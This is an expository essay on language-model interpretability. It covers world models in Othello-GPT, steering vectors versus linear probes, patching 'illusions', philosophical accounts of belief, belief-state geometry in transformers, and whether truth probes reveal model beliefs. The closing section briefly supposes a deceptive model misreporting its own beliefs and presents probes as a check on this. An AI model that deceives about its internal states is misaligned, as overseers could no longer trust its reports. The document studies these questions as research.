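- A world model is learned if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input.
- It is emergent if no simple function could read it from the output, since otherwise the task itself would more or less force the network to compute it.
- It is causal if it determines the output or some aspect of it.

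Othello-GPT shows why the first of these matters. Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that a linear function of the moves is enough to tell which squares are occupied, because a disc never leaves the board. Decoding "empty" from the hidden states is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything. Decoding who owns each disc is better evidence, since ownership depends on all the captures so far and is not a linear function of the moves. The interventions show that the network's representation of the board affects its output, though only partly, given the shortcuts it uses late in the game.

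The same condition casts doubt on a well-known 2023 finding that linear probes can read the locations of places from a language model's hidden states. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of such facts, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say more work is needed to show that the network learned its map. They also expect a general-purpose language model to have at most local world models, which work only for some kinds of input.

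The 2025 definition of a world model is deliberately weak. It requires a network to represent the current state of the world, but not to work out what would happen if something changed. A single neuron can meet this definition. One neuron, found in 2017 in a network trained on Amazon reviews, tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing its activation at one value or the other made the network write positive or negative text. In psychology, by contrast, Kenneth Craik described the mind as building "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events. Having a world model in the 2025 sense therefore does not imply that a network can foresee the consequences of actions. To show that it can, researchers would have to test whether it computes the results of actions it has not yet taken.

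## What steering shows about the states a model uses

The Othello researchers changed a model's hidden states to test a hypothesis about what those states represented. Other researchers change hidden states to get different behaviour, such as more truthful answers from a chatbot. When this kind of steering works, researchers often also argue that because adding a vector for truthfulness made the answers more truthful, the model represents truthfulness along that vector and uses that representation.

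### Adding a vector to a hidden state

In additive steering, as described earlier, a researcher replaces a hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv

To find v, researchers usually start from texts with and without the concept, such as positive and negative reviews. The simplest choice is the mean difference, the average hidden state of the positive reviews minus that of the negative ones. Another is the weight vector w of a linear probe trained to separate the two groups. Researchers can also pair the texts, subtract one hidden state from the other in each pair, and take the principal component along which these differences vary most.

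The word "uses" can stand for three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that v can cause the behaviour, meaning that moving the state along v changes the output. A successful steering experiment shows this directly.

A stronger claim is that v causes the behaviour in normal operation, without steering. This requires that hidden states vary along v across ordinary inputs and that this variation affects the output. But adding v can produce the behaviour even if the model never uses v on ordinary inputs.

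The strongest claim is that the direction v has its effect because of its content. A direction that only raised the probability of the word "great" would make reviews sound more positive even if it did not carry the information that the customer enjoyed the meal.

### Representation engineering

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) grouped reading and changing hidden states under one name and treated representations as the basic unit of analysis. It divided the field into "reading", which locates representations of concepts such as truthfulness and emotion or of functions such as lying, and "control", which changes them. Zou and colleagues expected a better understanding of representations to improve control. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that reading vectors could be used directly for control, since adding one could make a model's output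 honest and subtracting it could make the model lie. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), describes reading and control as two steps of one method, in which control applies what reading has found.

Reading and control may use different directions. Reading finds a direction that separates two groups of texts, while control needs a direction along which a push changes the output. Calling both "the representation of honesty" makes it easy to assume that they are the same. A small calculation shows why they may differ.

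### Why the best probe may not be the best push

Suppose hidden states have only two entries, and texts with the concept score 1 higher on both, on average. The mean difference is then (1, 1). Within each group of texts, the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Since the first entry is noisier, a good classifier relies on it less. The best linear classifier for normally distributed groups divides each difference by its variance:

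w = (1/4, 1/1) = (0.25, 1)

The angle θ between this direction and the mean difference follows from

cos θ = (0.25 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√1.0625 × √2) ≈ 0.857

which gives about 31 degrees. Along w the AUROC is 0.79, against 0.74 along the mean difference, so w is the better direction for reading.

The noise in the first entry doesn't matter for changing the state. Adding the mean difference, (1, 1), turns an average state without the concept into an average state with it. A push of the same length along w adds about (0.34, 1.37), which is too little in the first entry and too much in the second. If the later layers add up the two entries, this push has 86% of the effect of the mean difference. If they use only the second entry, it has a larger effect than the mean difference. The example shows that a good probe can be a poor guide to what should be added, but it gives no general rule about which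 direction steers better.

Brain researchers have long faced a similar problem. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a decoder's weights, which they call a filter, from the pattern the decoder detects. Imagine one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first isolates the brain signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because only the first electrode picks up the brain signal. The second electrode's weight is equally large in magnitude because it cancels the heartbeat.

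Someone building a brain–computer interface needs the filter to read the signal accurately. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, and might remove the wrong tissue by relying on the filter. For linear decoders, Haufe and colleagues convert the filter into the pattern by multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the example with two entries, multiplying (0.25, 1) by the variances 4 and 1 gives (1, 1), the mean difference. Steering a model is closer to the surgeon's task, which is a reason to try the mean difference first.

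### Probing and steering at equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness they used true and false answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common falsehoods, and for sentiment 2,000 Yelp reviews. Instead of comparing just one probe with the mean difference, they computed a series of 14 directions running from one to the other:

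w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, noisy directions get less weight, as they do in a good classifier. As λ grows, the direction of w_λ approaches that of the mean difference. In the two-entry example, λ = 0 gives (0.25, 1), and λ = 10 gives a vector proportional to (0.79, 1).

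Steering a model hard enough along almost any direction has some effect. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much steering along each direction changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences, and compared all the directions at strengths that caused the same small change in those predictions.

At the main layer, near the middle of each model, probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance within the groups, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance. For truthfulness, steering along the direction near the best probe moved the model towards true answers only 21–64% as much as steering along the mean difference. The probe end of the series lay roughly 60 to 75 degrees from the mean difference in these models, compared with 31 degrees in the example with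 two entries.

For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them steered 27–56% better. Much of this gain arose because the probe was trained on long review excerpts while the steering prompts were short. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the gain disappeared in two models and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

They then repeated the comparison at ten depths, giving 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions did. They counted a direction among the best if its score was within one standard error of the top score, and in 55 of the 59, the two sets of best directions did not overlap. The one exception among the 60 was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not make the answers more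 truthful and the same direction was best for both steering and probing.

However, the mean difference does not always steer better than a probe. When Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the truthfulness prompts and slightly changed the format, the direction near Gemma's best probe steered 30% better than the mean difference. There is good evidence that the best direction for reading a state differs from the best one for changing it, but which direction steers best depends on the concept, the layer and the prompt.

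Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe, and a transferred mean difference kept 44–93% of the steering effect of that model's own mean difference. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases, but the cases come from only three models and aren't independent, and nine of the 12 were inconclusive by thresholds fixed in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering. Still, directions for reading a concept seem to transfer better than directions for changing it, which would be odd if the same direction served both purposes.

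### Pathways that are normally idle

Even a vector that steers well may play no part in the model's normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for patching, a method that looks safer than additive steering because it takes its values from real runs. In patching, a researcher records how far the model's state lies along v on one input, then moves the state to the same position along v during a run on another input, leaving everything else unchanged.

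Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

so the output always equals the input. Only the third unit passes the input on. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect, but its value is always 0.

We now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their difference has the component (2, 2, 0) along v. Adding this component to the second state gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

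This direction would also pass a probing test, because the state's position along v is proportional to the input. A probe can read the input from v because of the first unit, and intervening along v changes the output because of the second, but no information reaches the output along v in an ordinary run. A successful probe and a successful intervention together therefore don't show that the model normally uses a direction. Additive steering doesn't need the first unit, since adding 2 to the second unit raises the output by 4.

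Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. If a sentence first mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name. Each transformer layer also has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The block in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing to this task.

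Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction inside this block so that patching it would push the model towards the wrong name. They trained another in the hidden state after the same layer. The table shows the percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong one that patching removed. Above 100%, the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What they patched | Lead lost | Predictions flipped |
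|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole activation of the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The disconnected part has no effect on the relevant later computation. Removing it eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward block but little of the effect in the hidden state. Patching the whole block even slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect hardly depended on what the block had learned. They call such results an "interpretability illusion".

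### The dispute over the "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". They regard the effects as simple facts about how networks work, which good methods should discover. They point out that the patch flipped only 4.2% of predictions, although GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues think a loss of 46.7% matters for a single component, because three such components together would change the answer.

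Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because even the third unit of the small network, which determines the output, fails it. What remains of that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, but only if the remaining vector is left at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 for both the third unit and the idle direction. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic shows otherwise. Without rescaling, the idle direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the third unit's 1.8. So the test does not distinguish the two in this network, with or without rescaling.

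Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in the small network are artificial, since rotating its hidden layer turns the idle direction into the working one. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would mix the activations of separate components.

Much of the dispute comes from different meanings of "use". Both sides agree that the direction in the feed-forward block can change the output. Makelov and colleagues deny that it does so in normal operation. The result for the whole block supports them but doesn't quite prove their case, because the block might contain two working directions whose effects normally cancel out. They admit this is possible but think it is unlikely to be common.

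Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing every trained direction with a patch of the whole state, because that patch involves no training and transfers only what the network computed. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. So if one direction moves the output three times as far as the whole state does, the rest of the state must move it back by twice the whole state's effect.

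They found this ratio in a small Qwen model on film reviews, for a direction in the last state before the output. The direction's training had rewarded ever larger effects. In tests on fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when the directions were instead trained to match the effect of the whole state. A larger steering effect is therefore not by itself better evidence that the model uses a direction. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, in GPT-2's hidden state, has a somewhat larger effect than the whole state.

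### Whether the content explains the effect

Another experiment by Sadeghi and Becker shows how hard it is to establish what a steering vector is about. They asked the same three models 4,000 factual questions, allowed them to reply "I don't know", and collected six answers to each question. They computed a direction for "unknown" as the mean difference between questions that received no correct answers and questions that received at least one.

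Steering along this direction turned many uncertain errors (wrong answers that the model rarely repeated) into "I don't know". These replies rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on those questions, but by only 2 to 5 points on questions where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. This suggests, but does not establish, that the direction represents a lack of knowledge and that the model uses it to decide when to abstain.

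However, before any steering, the models had answered "I don't know" to 68–92% of the questions in the "unknown" group, depending on the model. The direction may therefore represent that the model is about to abstain, which would explain the steering effect just as well.

As a control, steering along random directions with the same side effect raised abstention on the uncertain errors by only 1 to 9 points, so the "unknown" vector has an effect that an arbitrary direction does not. But stronger steering along random directions also affected uncertain errors much more than confident ones. The difference between uncertain and confident errors is therefore weak evidence about the vector's content, because almost any disturbance changes uncertain answers.

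Steering a model successfully with one vector does not show that only that vector works. An "unknown" direction transferred from Qwen to Gemma was more than 90 degrees from Gemma's own, but it raised abstention on Gemma's uncertain errors by 7 points, compared with 18 for Gemma's own direction and 1 for a random one.

### When an intervention is better evidence than a probe

Despite these problems, many researchers consider causal evidence stronger than decoding. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word they spell from the ripples. This might succeed with good enough equipment, but it wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. An intervention can at least show whether a state affects what the system does. Wu and colleagues add that a neuron's activity can correlate strongly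 with a concept and still have little or no effect on tasks that involve the concept.

This reply is clearly right about whether a state can cause a behaviour, since decoding provides no evidence of that. An intervention is stronger evidence about normal operation if it keeps the state within the range that ordinary inputs produce, and if patching the whole state at the same place moves the output in the same direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening where all the information has to pass, as in the hidden state, rather than inside a component that the information can bypass.

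Removing a direction from a model's activations, as in amnesic probing, is a more direct test of whether the model normally uses it than adding the direction, because removal shows whether the behaviour depends on differences that were already there. If the behaviour does not change, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may store the same information elsewhere, or other components may take over when one fails.

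A change in behaviour supports a claim about content only if the proposed content predicts it and other explanations do not. Millière and Buckner likewise require that the change fit the hypothesis and not result from a mere disturbance. The Othello interventions meet this standard well, because changing one disc should make particular moves legal and others illegal, and a general disturbance would be very unlikely to produce the same changes. Steering for truthfulness usually yields a much vaguer prediction, that more answers will be true. A vector that made a model more cautious, or less likely to repeat popular sayings, could have the same effect.

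## Belief as an attitude, as a degree of confidence and as a state of a filter

Nanda and colleagues wrote that Othello-GPT came to "believe" in an altered board. Whether it did depends on what belief is, and philosophers have several accounts. The word has another use in probability theory, where a "belief state" is a set of probabilities that anyone can calculate by hand. Researchers have found such probabilities in the hidden states of language models, but this may not mean that the models have beliefs in any of the philosophers' senses.

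### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers use "belief" for anything a person takes to be true, such as that there is a mug on the desk, and not just for creeds and considered opinions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* contrasts beliefs with desires by their "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, so if there is no mug, the belief is mistaken, whereas a desire for a mug is only unsatisfied.

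Most philosophers of mind accept the core of a representational account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). On this account, believing something normally involves having an internal state that has that content and plays the right role. For example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and stores a representation of the fact. Days later, a video about molluscs reactivates the representation, and Kai mentions the fact to their daughter. Jerry Fodor thought of such a representation as a sentence in an inner "language of thought", available for reasoning and planning.

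Fred Dretske started from internal systems whose function is to track features of the world. Some bacteria, for example, contain magnets that guide them downwards, away from water with too much oxygen for them. In Dretske's view, the magnets represent the direction of safe water, but the bacteria have no beliefs. He held that beliefs require many such systems working together, partly learned and ready to guide behaviour. He regarded exactly how many as a matter of terminology.

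According to dispositional accounts, to believe something is to be disposed to agree with it, to be surprised if it turns out false, and to rely on it when making plans. Suppose an alien named Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. There may be no single internal state behind these dispositions, just as a chess program can regularly bring its queen out early although no line of its code specifies this. If a dispositional account is right, a probe's failure to find a belief inside a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

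The standard objection to dispositionalism is that behaviour also depends on other beliefs and desires. People who expect rain take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry, and a Muscovite who believed in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to keep quiet. Many dispositionalists now count private reactions, such as silent disapproval, as well as behaviour, and refer to other mental states when they describe a disposition.

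On Daniel Dennett's interpretationist account, having beliefs consists in behaving in patterns that are best predicted by attributing beliefs. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on food. Physics is no practical help in predicting this, but it makes sense if she believes that a hurricane may be coming and wants to be safe. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would also have beliefs if its moves were hard to predict from its program but easy to predict by assuming that it wants to protect its queen.

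Many philosophers define belief by its typical causes and effects, a view called functionalism that is compatible with versions of all three accounts. They often give four examples. Seeing a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that it is red. Beliefs combine to produce further beliefs that follow from them. A belief that an action will bring about a result, together with a desire for that result, produces an intention to act. People usually assert what they believe when they have no reason to hide it.

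### Credence, standing beliefs and acceptance

People are more confident of some beliefs than of others. A credence expresses confidence as a number, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. A common definition uses bets. Someone who would pay up to $0.75 for a ticket worth $1 if a restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open.

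A high credence does not always amount to a belief. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000 should have a credence of 0.9999 that they will lose, but may still regard the question as open. The same person may believe outright that their son is at school, even though their credence in that is much lower. Philosophers therefore disagree about whether credence and belief are separate attitudes and, if they are, which is more basic.

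Language models produce probabilities at every step, and these are easy to mistake for credences. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that they "concern the next token, not the strength of belief". After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a low probability simply because many writers would continue with "a planned city". In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have credences, they add, the methods used to measure them may not track the truth, in which case most published claims about a model's credences would be false.

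Philosophers also distinguish standing beliefs from occurrent ones. Someone who thinks plaid ties are hideous has the standing belief all the time, but has the occurrent belief only when the thought comes to mind. A language model computes hidden states only while it processes text, so a probe of those states could at most detect something like an occurrent belief. A standing belief would have to be a lasting property of the model's weights, such as a tendency to produce a certain hidden state whenever the subject comes up. To show that a model has one, researchers would have to test it on many different texts about the subject.

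A person can also act on a claim without believing it. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, calls this attitude acceptance, and argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. A scientist may build on a theory without thinking it literally true. Conversely, someone who believes that a ladder is stable may refuse to take this for granted until they have checked it, because a fall would be so bad. Bratman also distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and pretence. If a language model relies on a statement throughout one task, this is at best evidence of acceptance. Evidence of belief would have to include the model relying on the statement in other tasks, where nothing in the instructions favours it.

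### The belief state of a hidden process

A hidden Markov process is always in one of several states that an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a visible symbol and then either stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far.

Suppose a process has two states and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits the symbol A with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, and otherwise emits B. An observer knows these numbers, considers both states equally likely at the start, and then sees A twice.

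| Event | Calculation | Probability of state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 |
| The observer sees A | (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) | 0.80 |
| The process may switch | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.74 |
| The observer sees A | (0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) | 0.92 |

In this procedure, called a Bayesian filter, each A makes state 1 more likely, and each possible switch moves the probability back towards one half. If the second symbol had been B, the probability would have fallen from 0.74 to about 0.42.

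The belief state differs from the prediction of the next symbol. When state 1 has a probability of 0.74, the next symbol is A with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64. In this process, the belief state can also be calculated from the prediction, but in some processes it cannot. One example is a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. An observer who has seen nothing gives the next digit an even chance of being 0. So does an observer who has just seen 01, because the random digit must come next. But only the second observer knows that the digit after that will be 0.

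Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* to explain why a model trained only to predict the next symbol might still track the belief state. Two belief states can give the same prediction now and different predictions later, so a model that discarded the difference would eventually make worse predictions.

### A fractal in small transformers

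Shai and colleagues write the filter as a single formula:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting the symbol x and moving to state j, given state i. Multiplying ηT⁽ˣ⁾ by the column of ones, **1**, sums its entries, and dividing by that sum makes the new probabilities add up to one. For the symbol A in the two-state example, the rows of the matrix are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this matrix gives (0.37, 0.13), and rescaling gives (0.74, 0.26), as in the table.

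They trained a small transformer, with four layers and 64 numbers in each activation vector, on a process called Mess3 that has three hidden states and three symbols. The training data contained only the symbols. A belief state over the three hidden states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the process is in one particular state. The belief states that Mess3 can produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales.

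Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief state for every input and used linear regression to find a map from the transformer's last hidden state a to the belief state b:

b ≈ Wa + c

The mapped points closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. To check that the regression alone could not have produced the pattern, they randomly shuffled the belief states among the inputs. The mapped points then collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

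The fractal does not show that the model tracks belief states as opposed to next-symbol predictions, because in Mess3, as in the two-state example, either can be calculated from the other by a linear map. Better evidence comes from a process that emits two random digits and then a third digit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the belief states that Shai and colleagues read from the transformer matched distances between the correct belief states with an R² of 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. In this case, no single layer's hidden states were enough for the regression, so it used those of all the layers together.

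Shai and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT's board representations are also belief states. A perfect observer of the moves is never uncertain about the board, because the list of moves determines it.

They did not test whether the transformer updates its belief states by anything like Bayes' rule, and they did not intervene on those states. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, did intervene on belief states in transformers trained on the joint output of two simple automata that react to each other. They found a separate belief state for each automaton. When they replaced one of these with the belief state from another sequence, the transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those a Bayesian filter would make from the new combination. The intervention did not work well in some other processes.

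Ehrlich and colleagues describe this as steering "individual agents' beliefs", which makes it sound as if the automata had beliefs. But the distributions are about the automata's memory states, and an observer would compute them.

### Larger models and more natural text

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six pretrained language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. Thirty of the processes were new, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. After thousands of letters, the models predicted the next one well. A linear map could then recover the belief state from the models' hidden states, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 in the best layer.

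For two of the four families of processes, the map recovered the belief state better than is possible from the correct next-letter probabilities or their logarithms alone. Results were mixed for a third family. The fourth was Mess3, where a linear map cannot be used to distinguish the belief state from the next-letter probabilities. Balcells and colleagues also changed the hidden states at the last ten letters to match a different history. The models' predictions shifted towards those appropriate to the new belief state, but not when the researchers inserted a random one.

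This shows that the part of the hidden state they changed affects predictions, but a belief state also contains the next-letter probabilities, which may have caused the shift. Balcells and colleagues therefore changed belief states without changing those probabilities. The change carried through to later layers, but they say it is unresolved whether it influences predictions beyond the next letter. The models also at most approximated the ideal filter. In each family of processes, the median accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B only matched that of a simple method that uses the last three to five letters, and most of the other models had similar results.

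In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-1B read numbers drawn from a bell curve. They define the model's "implicit beliefs" as posteriors over hidden variables, here the curve's mean and spread. Their evidence is mostly the model's predictions for the next number, which came to match the curve. But a prediction for the next number differs from a posterior over the mean. After 1,000 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer knows the mean to within about 3, but its guess for the next number will typically still be off by about 100. The experiment shows that the model's hidden states vary smoothly with the mean and spread of the data, along curved paths, but it does not measure how uncertain the model is about the mean.

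Nobody knows the hidden states in ordinary text, so there is no correct belief state to compare with. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden state to the text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next and occasionally switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a model with 110 million parameters on the documents alone.

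A linear map from this model's hidden states to the ideal observer's belief state had an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction for 57.7% of tokens, against 76.2% for the ideal observer. A control model, trained on documents in which the active direction could switch to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. Most of the fit therefore seems to come from information in the words about the active direction, and only the remaining 0.08 from information about which direction tends to follow which. Jerpelea did not intervene on the model's hidden states.

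In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B without planting any first. The search was for groups of features whose combined activity on web text fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as a belief state would. Of 13 candidates, five predicted the next token better as a group than any single feature did, and none of three control groups passed this test. Only one of the five also did well when Levinson steered the model with it, scoring 0.42 against 0.36 for the best control group. That candidate seems to distinguish first-person from third-person text. Levinson calls the results preliminary evidence and says they do not confirm that the model tracks belief states.

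The evidence for belief states is therefore strong in small transformers trained on artificial processes, and good in larger models given the output of such processes. It is still limited for the ordinary text that language models mostly process.

### From a belief state to a belief

Even if language models represent belief states and update them as evidence comes in, it does not follow without further premises that they have beliefs about the world in the philosophical sense. A model represents a belief state when its hidden states contain a distribution over the states of the process that generated its input. To have a belief in the philosophical sense, the model must take something about the world to be true in a way that shapes what it says and does.

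One of these premises concerns what the distribution is about. For a model trained on Mess3, the hidden state of the process is at least a fact about the program that generated the symbols. The process behind human writing includes the writer's opinions, purpose and style. A good predictor of a text that calls the Earth flat should give a high probability to the author being a flat-earther, which is different from having a high credence that the Earth is flat. To show that a model believes something about the Earth, researchers would have to find a state that tracks the shape of the Earth and stays the same when the author's opinion changes.

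The mathematics also leaves open what a belief state is about. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov processes can generate the same sequences. These processes share the same probabilities of future symbols. A belief state that predicts text perfectly is therefore equally compatible with many descriptions of the hidden states, and an argument for one of them has to come from outside the mathematics.

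The state also needs a wider role. Shai and colleagues' transformers only predict the next symbol. Of the four connections that functionalists mention, they have at most something like the one from perception to belief. They do not combine the belief state with other beliefs, use it to pursue a goal or assert anything about it. A large language model could in principle do more. Researchers could ask it which state the process is in, or give it a task where the best choice depends on that state, and then test whether changing the belief state changes the answer or choice accordingly.

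Even then, a probability of 0.92 for state 1 would be closer to a credence than to an outright belief, as the lottery example shows. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that the theory of ideal prediction does not predict how a model generalises from its training data to other sequences.

Some transformers already satisfy thin accounts of belief. If having a credence only means being disposed to bet accordingly, a transformer trained on the two-state process could qualify. Its next-symbol probabilities are much like bets, and after one A it would give another A a probability of about 0.64, as someone with a credence of 0.74 in state 1 should. If believing only requires a learned internal state that tracks something outside the system and guides its behaviour, the transformers whose predictions Ehrlich and colleagues changed also qualify. But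 a spreadsheet containing the filter's formula would satisfy the betting account too, and few people would say that it has beliefs. Anyone who accepts one of these accounts can say that these transformers have beliefs, but it does not follow that they reason, plan or speak sincerely as believers normally do.

Dennett's account is harder to apply because it requires behaviour that is difficult to predict from a system's design and easier to predict by attributing beliefs and desires. Anyone who knows the filter's formula can use it alone to predict what a well-trained small transformer will do, so attributing beliefs to the transformer adds little. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is a much better candidate because of how it behaves, not because of its belief states.

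Dretske's and Fodor's accounts both require more than the experiments show. Dretske wanted many tracking systems working together, but the transformers that Ehrlich and colleagues studied have only one for each automaton. Fodor held that beliefs have recombinable parts, which a list of three probabilities lacks. On his account, these parts are why anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi.

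### Four quantities that papers call "belief"

Papers on language models use "belief" for at least four things that researchers measure in different ways. The table shows what a value of 0.9 would mean for each.

| Sense of "belief" | What researchers measure | What 0.9 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | The probability the model gives to an answer such as "true" | The model would give this answer in about nine out of ten samples |
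| Probe score | The output of a classifier trained on hidden states | The classifier gives the label "true" a probability of 90% |
| Belief state | A distribution over a generator's states, read from hidden states | The distribution gives one of the states a probability of 90% |
| Defended claim | What the model still says when someone challenges it | The model keeps to its claim in nine out of ten challenges |

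A model can meet one of these definitions of belief without meeting the others. It may assign high probability to "true" but change its answer at the first objection, and a probe may score a statement as true when the model answers that it is false. For a statement about geography, there may be no belief state to measure, because nobody has specified a process with a hidden state that corresponds to the statement.

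A single paper can use the word "belief" in several senses. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief state as a probability distribution over a space of concepts. To measure it, the researchers stop Llama-3.1-8B after each sentence of a story and ask how happy, sad or frightening the story is on a scale from 0 to 10. They average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, and divide by 10. They call the result the model's belief in the concept and train linear probes to predict it from the hidden states.

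This average does not show how uncertain the model is. The value is 0.5 if the model puts all its probability on a happiness rating of 5, and also if it splits its probability evenly between 0 and 10. The value therefore measures how happy the model rates the story, not how confident it is that the story is happy. Bigelow and colleagues' probes predict these ratings well, with a typical error of 0.09 for emotions, and steering changes the ratings. They conclude that language models "can be shown to track rigorous definitions of belief over time", at least in simple cases. Under their stated definition, that conclusion would require evidence about a distribution, but they measured only its average.

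*Theory of Space* (2026), a test of how models explore their surroundings, uses "belief" in another sense, for what a model reports when asked. The models have to state their map of a space and how uncertain they are about the parts they have not seen. The paper uses "belief probes" to find errors in these maps. A reader who knows probes only as classifiers trained on hidden states could easily mistake the results for evidence about the model's internal states.

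## Whether truth probes measure what a model believes

A language model's reports of its own beliefs are unreliable. A model that makes things up about the world may do the same about itself, and a deceptive model would have a reason to. A truth probe might avoid this problem because it uses only the model's hidden states, so its output can differ from the model's answer. Whether that output reflects what the model believes depends on what the probe has learned to detect.

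### Training with labels and without them

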